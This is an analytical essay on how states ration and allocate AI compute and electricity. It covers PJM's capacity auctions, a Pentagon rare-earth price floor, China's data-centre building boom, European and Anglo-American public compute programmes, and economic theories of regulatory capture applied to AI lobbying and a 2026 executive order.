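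The shortage may be smaller than it looked. Utilities have since cut their forecasts of demand from large users, and PJM might need to buy as little as 630 megawatts, according to analysts cited in Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026). Howland's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026) reports that the market's independent monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the last four auctions to data centres. Much of that share comes from data centres that utilities expected but that had not been built. Like the wartime agencies that asked for more steel than they needed, developers have little reason to limit how much power they request.

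PJM also tried to ration directly. It proposed to connect large users that brought no new supply if they agreed to cut their consumption before a grid emergency. FERC rejected the proposal in October because it appeared to discriminate against large users and intruded on the states' control of retail rates, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*. FERC did approve a register of users that need 50 megawatts or more, which should make double-counting easier to spot.

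The last auction under the cap is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026. Consumer advocates and the market monitor want PJM to postpone it until the forecast leaves out data centres, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*. PJM's board refused, arguing that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the cap already protects customers.

### A guaranteed price for rare earths

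The Pentagon used a price floor in 2025 to create supply. MP Materials runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, at Mountain Pass in California. Its most valuable product is an oxide of neodymium and praseodymium, two metals used in powerful magnets for missiles, electric motors and data-centre hard drives. Chinese companies dominate the business, so American investors have reason to worry that they will sell cheaply enough to ruin a new competitor.

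In July 2025 the Pentagon guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for ten years, nearly twice the market price at the time. The deal relied partly on Title III of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also agreed to buy $400 million of preferred shares, which put it on course to become the company's largest shareholder, and promised that all the magnets made at a planned factory would have buyers for ten years.

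The guarantee lets customers pay the market price, unlike a law that forbids sales below $110. If the market price is $60, customers pay $60 and the Pentagon pays the company the other $50. On 3,000 tonnes a year, that would cost taxpayers $150 million. Customers have no reason to buy less, so the state doesn't end up with unsold metal. Once the magnet factory is running, the Pentagon receives 30% of any amount by which the price exceeds $110.

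Soon after the deal, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs committed $1 billion to finance the factory, and within days Apple agreed to buy $500 million of magnets. This fits the prediction that a price floor makes it easier to borrow, although the Pentagon's shares and purchase promise must have helped too. The company expects to start up the factory in 2028, so the main test of the policy is still to come. Output of the oxide was already growing before the deal, so it is hard to say how much of any later increase the floor caused.

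A ten-year guarantee on the rental price of a B200 would be riskier than one on the price of neodymium because the chip, unlike the metal, will become less useful between 2025 and 2035. India's five-year purchase carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

### What nobody can measure yet

According to theory, the largest loss from a price ceiling often comes from goods going to the wrong buyers, but none of these cases provides a measure of that loss. To measure it in India, researchers would need to know what each successful and rejected applicant would have paid for the same hours. In PJM's territory, the shortage from the July auction will not affect anyone until June 2028 at the earliest, and then only if demand grows as forecast.

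The effect on investment will take even longer to appear. Developers who decided against a power plant in 2026 because of the cap would probably not have finished it before the 2030s. PJM's simulation leaves out any such unbuilt plants because it recalculates the price using the offers that owners actually made. For India, there is no simulation of prices without the tender. The tender's rates are low compared with foreign rents, but that comparison does not show how many GPUs Indian companies would have installed if the government had paid more.

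## How do states share out compute without a market price?

Under India's tender, users pay part of the cost, so a start-up that hardly needs a GPU-hour has some reason not to ask for it. Many public programmes charge researchers nothing, so officials have to choose among applicants in another way.

| Method | How it works | Who does well |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Experts score written proposals | People with a publication record and time to write |
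| Queue | The first to apply gets the hours | People who hear early and can start at once |
| Quota | Each country, region or institution gets a fixed share | Members who would lose an open competition |
| Voucher | The state pays part of the bill at a data centre the user chooses | Users who can afford the rest |
| Lottery | Officials draw names from the eligible applicants | Newcomers, including those with weak projects |
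| Official priority | Officials put certain uses first | Anyone whose project fits the government's current aims, or can seem to |

States usually award large allocations of compute through peer review, which takes a lot of work. Fewer than 6% of proposals to the Genesis Mission succeeded, so if each proposal took one person two weeks, applicants did about 34 weeks of work for every project that started. Reviewers can judge whether a project is sound, but they are less able to judge whether it needs 20,000 GPU-hours or 60,000, so applicants have a strong incentive to request the larger amount.

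A lottery saves most of that work but sometimes picks the worse project. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has reviewers reject the weak applications for its small grants, then draws lots among the rest. This compromise would suit small allocations of compute, where a wrong choice wastes little.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, allocates compute differently depending on the size of the request. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing site, small companies can get a little time within two working days on a first-come basis. Experienced users can apply for up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a faster route, and larger projects wait for a cut-off date. Varying the method by size is sensible because, at the H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, misallocating 500 GPU-hours wastes about $1,400, and misallocating 500,000 wastes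 $1.4 million.

### Hayek's objection

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central office could gather the knowledge needed to use resources well. Much of that knowledge concerns particular circumstances, and people scattered across the economy hold it without writing it down. In his example, a tin mine closes and the price of tin rises. Each user then saves tin wherever that is easiest, without needing to know why the mine closed.

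An engineer renting GPUs may know that her job could run at night, fit on older chips or wait until a colleague has fixed the code. No application form covers all of this, and her answers would be out of date within days. When the rental price rises, she can act on what she knows without explaining it to anyone.

One reply is that compute is much easier to observe than tin. Cloud companies meter every GPU-hour, and five companies own most of the world's AI compute, so an official would not have to question thousands of firms. China has tested this idea with a monitoring system in Shenzhen, which by June 2026 covered about 72% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to *China Steps up Efforts to Build Integrated Nationwide Computing Power Network* (2026), a *People's Daily* article reprinted by the People's Government of Hunan Province.

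China found it easier to track its chips than to schedule work on them. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that at the end of 2025 the national test platform could schedule jobs on 110,000 petaFLOPS of capacity. (A petaFLOPS is a million billion calculations a second, roughly what one H100 can do.) That was about 7% of China's total of 1.59 million petaFLOPS.

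Another reply is that managers already plan compute on a large scale. In December 2025 OpenAI was using roughly as much compute as China's official national total, and its leaders divided it among teams without a public market. But OpenAI pays rent for what it uses, and its investors lose money if its managers choose badly. Large companies also see a need for internal prices. In 2009 Google engineers described an auction in which the company's teams used fixed budgets to bid for computing resources.

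Hayek's objection therefore still applies in a narrower form. A meter records that a job took 10,000 GPU-hours, but not whether 5,000 would have been enough, or what the next applicant would have done with that computing time. A product manager at the state telecom company China Mobile told the *People's Daily* that the network should assign jobs by urgency, budget and chip requirements. The budget matters most, because without one every user would call their job urgent, as American contractors did with priority ratings in 1942.

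### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China's government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing in February 2022, with eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) places it alongside national projects that move water, electricity and gas across the country. Western provinces would use their cheap renewable power and cool air to process data from the crowded east. Eastern data centres would keep the jobs that need an instant answer.

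The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts solar power in western China at as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. But a saving of that size would cut the total cost of an H100 data centre by less than 3%, based on IFP's US figures.

The cost of sending data over long distances can easily cancel out the saving. Hanso reports that a private line carrying one gigabit a second costs about 160,000 yuan ($22,000) a month, and that line rental makes up 75% of the cost of some jobs. Sending 10 terabytes over such a line takes about 22 hours. Some routes are also indirect. Data from the Qingyang cluster travels west to Lanzhou before going to the east coast.

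Many data centres in western China ended up storing data instead of processing it, and Chinese analysts began to call the project "Eastern Data, Western Storage". A Beijing industry association found that centres in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters had filled only 34–41% of their server racks.

### The building boom and the soft budget constraint

Local governments built far more than the plan required. A Reuters review of procurement documents, published in Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026) reports that one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan. It also explains that governments judged local officials by investment, number of racks and theoretical computing power, while companies care about the GPU-hours they sell. Officials could therefore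 meet all their targets even if a centre had no customers.

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in socialist economies, which he called the soft budget constraint. An organisation that expects the state to cover its losses has less reason to avoid them. It responds less to prices and wants to invest almost without limit, because it keeps the gains from successful projects and passes the losses from failed ones to the state.

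Suppose a data centre costs 100 million yuan and has a 30% chance of earning 200 million and a 70% chance of earning nothing. On average it loses 40 million, so a private investor would turn it down. If the investor expects the province to cover 80% of any loss, failure costs the investor 20 million, and the project makes the investor 16 million on average. The province can expect to pay 56 million.

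A project manager at a server company similarly told Reuters that investors and local governments built without regard to demand because they expected government bodies and state-owned firms to buy the computing time. But the constraint was not completely soft, since officials cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

A computing centre is expensive to run even when it sits empty. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) describes an empty one with about 1,000 chips that costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. That would be about 3.4 yuan per chip-hour used if every chip were busy all year, and more than 11 yuan at 30% use. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips.

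### How much is really idle?

Reuters' sources put use in the local centres at 20–30%. Other estimates look similar but measure different things. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) lists five meanings of "utilisation" in the industry:

- the share of racks that hold equipment
- the share of installed machines that are switched on
- how hard the chips work
- how much of their work advances a training run, after waits and breakdowns
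- how much of the capacity brings in paying customers

Huxiu reports that a Tencent Cloud manager calculated effective GPU use of 30% by multiplying two averages. Half of GPU capacity was in use, and the GPUs ran at 60% of their rated performance. Huxiu concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power is wasted. That overstates the waste, because even very good engineers can't keep a large cluster at its rated speed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, its chips achieved about 40% of their theoretical maximum.

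The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, found that Chinese AI centres supplied about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion of them, or 36.8%. The count probably leaves out a large part of the country's chips. About 434,000 chips running all year could supply 3.8 billion hours, and that many chips would match China's official capacity only if the average one was much faster than an H100.

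Use also varies widely around the average. Alibaba's chief executive says that almost no chips in the company's cloud are idle, according to 赛格大道. In an opinion article, *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱*, the Shanghai researcher 郭 (2026) puts use at 60–85% in the best medium-sized centres and 25–45% in most of the state-owned and western ones. UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) reports that only seven provinces had filled more than 75% of their racks. The evidence for widespread waste in local centres is strong, but it does not show that China as a whole has too much compute.

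### The central review and the vouchers

The NDRC began a national review in early 2025. Reuters reports that it tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also intended to require projects to have a minimum level of use and a signed agreement to buy the computing power. President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to invest in AI, computing power and electric vehicles. According to The Strategist, the government restated that data centres should reach at least 60% use, and barred new large ones from cities where existing centres were below 50%.

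A purchase agreement is a better test than a target for racks, because an official can fill racks with machines that nobody rents. Hanso reports that the city of Zhongwei now applies a similar test, rewarding builders only after they have found clients and installed the equipment. Even this test can fail if the client is another state body acting on instructions.

Local governments also tried to create demand with computing vouchers. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan and pays up to 80% of a small company's compute rental costs, according to Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies*. Chengdu pledged 100 million yuan for research institutions, and Shandong pledged 30 million for its own scheme.

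With an 80% subsidy, a company pays 2 yuan for a chip-hour that rents for 10, so it may use the hour for something worth only 3 yuan. This isn't wasteful if the chip would otherwise sit idle, because the extra cost of running it is mostly electricity. But if other customers are waiting for the chip, the voucher mainly pushes up the rent or displaces someone with a better use. Vouchers therefore work best when users can spend them only in centres with spare capacity. China's vouchers have partly worked against this. The Strategist notes that Beijing, Shanghai and Chengdu offered better terms than cities such as Kunming, which made the east more attractive for new data centres.

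### A national network for idle hours

The industry ministry and the three state telecom companies are building a network to sell the unused hours. An engineer at the ministry's think tank said in 2025 that users would state how much computing they needed without having to worry about which chips supplied it. His presentation gave 2028 as the target for connecting public computing power across the country.

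One obstacle is delay, since a signal in optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and equipment along the way adds more. The government wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but Reuters reports that many western centres missed this target. 郭 gives delays of up to 100 milliseconds between some places and Shanghai. Such delays hardly matter for training a model in one place or for a chatbot that takes seconds to answer, but they rule out controlling a vehicle remotely. They also make it difficult to split one training run between distant centres, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

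The software is harder to fix. Programs written for Nvidia chips usually rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, while Huawei's Ascend chips use CANN. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* doubts that one cloud service could combine the two smoothly, and suggests that customers may have to choose their hardware. That choice would help Nvidia centres more than others. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei chips are full, while most with lesser-known brands stand idle. Even with those brands listed on a national website, customers would still have to rewrite their programs to use them.

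The network's provider listings and user registrations have grown quickly. *China builds platform to hone AI edge* (Ma, 2025) reports that the ministry's platform had more than 100 providers and over 1,000 registered business users in August 2025. By September 2026 it had over 200 providers and 10,000 users, UDN reports. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that China had built more than 70 transmission channels between hubs and major regions by June. Registrations and listings are weak evidence of success because a company can register without renting anything. The number of idle GPU-hours sold would be a much better measure.

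Ma gives the example of a Beijing healthcare company that paid 10,000 yuan to run an AI job in Ningxia, when buying and maintaining its own servers would have cost over 2 million. Most of that saving comes from renting instead of buying. To show how much the network itself saved, the ministry would have to compare Ningxia's price with the rent for the same job in Beijing.

Construction has continued, and China's AI computing capacity reached 2,592 exaFLOPS (1 exaFLOPS is 1,000 petaFLOPS) at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year, according to Xinhua's *工信部：9月底我国智能算力规模同比增长146%* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030. A network that resells idle hours could also soften the budget constraint again if local builders come to expect it to find customers for whatever they build.

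### Planning, local incentives or export controls?

The central plan put too much capacity far from its users. According to 郭, western China has 32.6% of the country's AI computing capacity but only 11% of the demand. The planners expected distant centres to store data and train models, but demand then moved towards inference, and companies prefer to run much of that near their customers. Prices might not have prevented this mistake, since private investors also misjudge demand, but they would have given builders an earlier reason to stop.

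Local incentives explain the excess building better than the plan does. Shaanxi was not one of the chosen hubs, but it built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist. Central planners did not choose those sites, but they created the hub status that Shaanxi wanted, and the wider promotion system rewarded officials for visible investment.

American export controls mostly cause a different problem, a shortage of the best chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that in October 2026 a rack of Nvidia B300s sold for about $600,000 internationally and $2.8 million in China. It puts China's supply of AI chips for the year at up to 3.5 million, against demand of well over 5 million. Tencent has arranged to lease 100,000 GPUs in Southeast Asia.

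US export controls may have led some local centres to buy domestic chips that few customers wanted, but lifting the controls would make those chips even less attractive. The Chinese government also deepened the shortage when it told large companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. It is therefore hard to infer from the idle centres that export controls have failed, or from the shortage of B300s that China built too little.

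### Public compute in Europe, the United States and Britain

Western governments run much smaller programmes, mainly for researchers and small companies. EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with technical support, and 13 smaller "antennas", according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026). Since 2024, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot in the United States has offered researchers time on federal supercomputers, along with computing credits and other help from companies. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) began with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge.

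| | EuroHPC AI Factories | NAIRR pilot | Britain's AIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Largest machine, JUPITER: about 24,000 H100-class chips | Roughly 5,000 H100-equivalents at the start, across several machines | Isambard-AI: 5,448 H100-class chips |
| Share of OpenAI's compute in December 2025 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Main ways of choosing users | Queue for the smallest requests, review for larger ones | Review of proposals | Review, with priority for the government's AI Security Institute |

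Larger requests to EuroHPC take longer. Applicants for the smallest allocations wait two working days. The route for scientific AI projects had a cut-off about every two months in 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), so an applicant who just misses one waits about two months before review begins. A start-up with a competitor may prefer to rent GPUs commercially. At $2.74 an hour, renting the 50,000 GPU-hours offered through EuroHPC's faster route for companies would cost about $137,000.

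Comparable acceptance rates do not appear to exist for the three programmes. The NAIRR pilot chose 35 projects in its first round in May 2024 and has since supported several hundred. Project counts and lists of published papers measure activity rather than the programmes' effect, because good researchers might have found the compute elsewhere. A better evaluation would compare applicants who narrowly won an allocation with those who narrowly missed one, but no well-known study has done this for any of the three.

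Public supercomputers have supported some sizeable projects. Garrido-Merchán points to BigScience, an international collaboration that used publicly granted supercomputer time to produce an openly licensed language model in 2022. He also draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that shared resources last longer when users contribute in proportion to what they take. Most recipients of compute grants have to give little in return. States could require them to contribute by publishing their code or models, although start-ups would object to giving away their product.

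Public programmes also depend on annual budgets. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £500 million that its predecessor had promised for the AIRR and £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It later revived the Edinburgh machine and promised to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Centres funded this way can hardly expect a rescue, but their users also can't be sure that promised machines will arrive.

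None of the three programmes reaches frontier scale. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places JUPITER among the world's ten most powerful systems, but that ranking leaves out most of the private clusters that train frontier models. Meta used about 31 million H100-hours for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model of 2024. JUPITER could supply that many in about 54 days, and Isambard-AI in almost eight months, if every other user stopped work.

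The EU plans up to seven AI gigafactories, supported by up to €10 billion of public money. EuroHPC and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The largest must eventually have at least four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. If that refers to JUPITER, the minimum is about 96,000 chips.

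Even if each new chip matched five H100s, one such site would have less than a third of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025. It could still repeat Meta's 2024 training run in about three days. The first sites are unlikely to open before 2028.

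## When does the industry capture the body that oversees it?

A state body that hands out scarce compute gives companies a strong reason to influence its officials. Economists have several explanations of how that influence turns into capture, and each predicts something different.

### Why officials might serve the industry

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot to gain are easier to organise than millions of people who each lose a little. Suppose a licensing rule keeps new companies out of the GPU rental market, costing 100 million households $10 a year each and earning five established operators $160 million a year each. An operator would spend $5 million on lobbyists to keep the rule, but few households would spend an evening studying it to save $10. A politician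 who supports the rule therefore gains donors and loses very few votes.

Stigler also explained why an industry may prefer a barrier against newcomers over a cash subsidy. American oil import quotas cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. For AI, the theory predicts that large companies will prefer priority access to chips, or an expensive licence requirement, over a subsidy that any start-up can claim.

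Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, thought officials would also worry about the people who lose. In Peltzman (1976), *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, an official tries to maximise a majority M:

M = nf − (N − n)h

A policy that favours the industry benefits some voters and hurts others. A bigger favour makes the winners more likely, on balance, to support the official and the losers more likely to oppose the official, so at some point the next favour loses more votes than it gains.

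In the rental market used earlier to illustrate price ceilings, competing operators charge $3 per GPU-hour and a single owner of all the data centres would charge $4. Cutting the rent from $4 to $3.90 would cost the owner only $0.3 million a month and save customers $4.1 million, so even an official who owed the owner a favour would probably set the rent below $4. Raising it from $3 to $3.10 would give operators $5.7 million and cost customers only slightly more. Peltzman's model therefore predicts a rent between $3 and $4, whereas an industry in full control would get $4.

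In a 1991 model by the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a company knows its costs, an agency can sometimes discover them, and the legislature relies on the agency to report what it finds. Suppose the state wants 10 million GPU-hours from a company whose costs may be $2 or $2.80 an hour. Since the state doesn't know which, it pays $2.80 to be sure of getting them. If an official then discovers that the cost is $2 and reports it, the company will lose $8 million. The official's silence is therefore worth up to $8 million to the company, which might reward it with a job offer. On this theory, capture mostly consists of officials keeping quiet, and it is most likely where nobody outside the agency can check the facts.

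The legal scholar James Kwak uses the term "cultural capture" for cases where officials come to share an industry's views without being paid to (in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, 2014). An official who spends every week with AI engineers may adopt their view of which risks are serious without noticing the change. This form of capture is the hardest to detect because the engineers may also be right.

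Officials who hope for a later job in the industry might go easy on a future employer, or they might enforce complicated rules strictly so that companies will pay for their expertise. There is evidence for both. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found in 2014 that more staff left American bank regulators for private jobs when enforcement was tougher, which is hard to explain if banks were rewarding leniency.

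### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss think people diagnose capture far too easily. Under their demanding standard, anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong, and show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. They should also show that the industry intended the change and worked for it effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

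One of the most quoted pieces of evidence in the field, an 1892 letter by Richard Olney, fails this standard. Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which regulated railways. He expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records a prediction by one lawyer with a stake in the matter and is not evidence of what the commission then did.

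The public interest is hard to state, so Carpenter suggests in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that researchers could take it from the statutes an agency is supposed to carry out. This would work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission but not for the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statute of its own. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, complained that American AI industrial policy between 2019 and 2023 had no coherent account of the public good it was meant to serve, and if that is right, nobody could show that the policy had strayed from it.

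Capture can also be partial. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public still gains from the regulation, though less than it should, and strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with a new agency. They call it corrosive when an industry captures a body to loosen rules. Corrosive capture is easy to miss in AI because it might consist of officials never writing a rule.

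### The evidence from trucks and airlines

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. He estimated an equation of this form across the states, once for four-wheel trucks and once for six-wheel trucks:

W = a + bF + cH + dR

W is the weight limit, F is the number of trucks per 1,000 people in farming, H is the average distance the railways carried freight, and R is the share of roads with a good surface. Stigler expected higher limits where farmers owned many trucks and could demand such limits. He also expected them where railway journeys were long, because trucks threatened the railways mainly on short journeys, and where roads were good, because heavy trucks would damage them less. All three effects were in the direction he expected and statistically significant.

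The pattern is suggestive, but other explanations also fit it. Railway journeys were probably longest in large, thinly populated states, which may have had their own reasons to allow heavy trucks. Stigler noted that states might have built good roads because trucks were already useful there. ProMarket criticises his regressions as very basic, with no checks on whether the results survive small changes in method. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence, because concern about road damage can't explain why their load limits differed between trucks. A truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

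Stigler also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets. Larger and more urban occupations tended to get licences earlier, but more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant, and he claimed only a "modicum" of support for the theory. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), Posner preferred the economists' account of capture to its rivals but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

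Airlines are a stronger case. From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. According to Stigler, it had not allowed a single new major airline by 1971. It received 79 applications to start one between 1950 and 1974.

The Civil Aeronautics Board had no power over flights within a single state, so researchers could compare the fares it regulated with those of airlines that flew only inside California or Texas. A Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy published such a comparison in 1975.

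| Flight within one state | Miles | Fare | Similar flight under the CAB | Miles | Fare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles–San Francisco | 338 | $19 | Chicago–Minneapolis | 339 | $39 |
| Los Angeles–San Diego | 109 | $10 | Portland–Seattle | 129 | $22 |
| Dallas–Houston | 239 | $14 off-peak, $23 otherwise | Las Vegas–Los Angeles | 236 | $29 |

California's airlines were not completely unregulated, since a state commission oversaw their fares. Good weather and busy routes also made each seat cheaper to provide. But those advantages would have to be enormous to explain fares twice as high, and the Texas fares were lower too.

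The high fares did not make the airlines very rich. Because they could not compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and many planes flew half empty. The CAB also expected them to serve small towns at a loss. This fits Peltzman's theory better than Stigler's, because passengers in small towns shared in the benefits and the airlines earned less than they would have in a well-run cartel.

Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) probably the closest American regulation has come to a proven case of capture. A Justice Department official told the Senate in 1975 that regulators generally used their discretion to help the companies they oversaw. But the last part of Carpenter and Moss's standard requires proof that the airlines' own efforts caused the policy, and they find that proof "elusive". The CAB may have sincerely believed that competition would ruin the airlines.

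### When the industry lost

Congress soon began to dismantle the kind of regulation Stigler described, which counted against his theory. It deregulated airlines in 1978, although most of the big airlines objected. In 1980 it opened trucking to new companies, although the established firms and the truckers' union objected. ProMarket also cites natural gas and telecommunications as examples.

Some of this is weak evidence against Stigler. *Rail and Truck Reform* (Regulation, 1983) describes a 1976 railway law as the first in American history to reduce regulation in any part of transport, but the railways had wanted more freedom over their rates. Airlines were wasting their high fares on empty seats, so they had less to defend than Stigler assumed. Trucking is stronger evidence, because an ICC licence could be worth a great deal by keeping rivals out, and truckers fought to preserve that value.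 The ICC itself began to loosen its control in December 1976, when it voted, over strong dissent, to enlarge the areas around big cities where trucks were exempt from its regulation.

In a later chapter of their book, Moss and Carpenter add that the old account of capture fits health, safety and environmental agencies poorly, because they oversee many industries at once. A body devoted to AI compute would be more like the CAB, since it would deal with a few companies every day and could decide which of them grew.

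### AI companies' lobbying

Research on capture in AI mostly records influence or opinions about it. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned the industry's ability to set the agenda, 13 direct advocacy, and 10 influence over academics. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules or none at all. The interviews help identify possible channels of influence, but experts who already study capture are likely to see it, and their views don't show that any policy changed.

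An older study by Jason and Susan Yackee comes closer to measuring influence. They compared more than 30 American rules issued between 1994 and 2001 with almost 1,700 public comments on the drafts, and found that agencies altered rules to suit business but not other groups. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how public comments on AI introduce evidence to regulators. A rule change that follows a business comment doesn't necessarily show capture, because the comment may have pointed out a real mistake. Studying comments also can't detect influence over decisions made without inviting public comment.

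Spending on lobbying has grown quickly. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each company set a record. The headline's $7.5 million comes from a watchdog group, but the companies' filings add up to $5.79 million. Three years earlier, Anthropic had just registered to lobby and spent at least $50,000 in the quarter, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023).

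These sums are still modest. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter on lobbying, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Anthropic's lobbying cost about 0.02% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so a small improvement in its access to chips would repay the expense many times over. The figures also leave out election spending, which is larger. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a rival group funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who want lighter rules.

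Lobbying totals are weak evidence of capture, because they don't show what the companies wanted or whether they got it. Anthropic's lobbying included a bill that would make data centre developers bear their own electricity costs, and OpenAI's included antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Amba Kak, a former FTC adviser who now helps run the AI Now Institute, says companies lobby for government support as much as against regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). A coordinating body would hand out that kind of support.

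The companies have also lost some important fights, which suggests that they don't fully control their regulators. They failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*. In June 2026, the government used export controls to halt the spread of Anthropic's Fable model. The FTC has also demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy.

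### Moves between laboratories and government

People move in both directions between AI companies and the agencies that deal with them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models before release.

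Other officials come from investment firms or leave for lobbying firms. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, was a senior partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, is now a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR. Officials can also leave and become critics of the industry, as Kak did.

Nobody appears to have published a full count of these moves, and a count alone would prove little. CAISI could hardly test frontier models without people who understand them, and most of those people have worked at a laboratory. The War Production Board had the same problem with its company-paid executives. Comparing decisions, as Tabakovic and Wollmann did with patents, would give better evidence. It would be a serious warning sign if CAISI's evaluators consistently reported fewer dangers in the models of companies that later hired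 them.

### The executive order of May and June 2026

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company would not release it publicly. The draft order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to such models for up to 90 days before release, so that officials and selected companies could fix the weaknesses first. It explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

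*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before its start, when some invited executives were already on their way to Washington. That morning David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, had telephoned the president. Sacks had attended official briefings that week and said he would not oppose the plan, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). But on the call he warned that voluntary review could slow companies down and that a later administration could make it compulsory.

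Accounts of the other calls conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says that Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Musk said he spoke to Trump only after Trump had declined to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Semafor reports that Musk and others worked partly through sympathetic staff in the vice president's office and at the National Economic Council.

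Trump signed an order with the same title on 2 June. The Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the rest was almost the same as the May draft.

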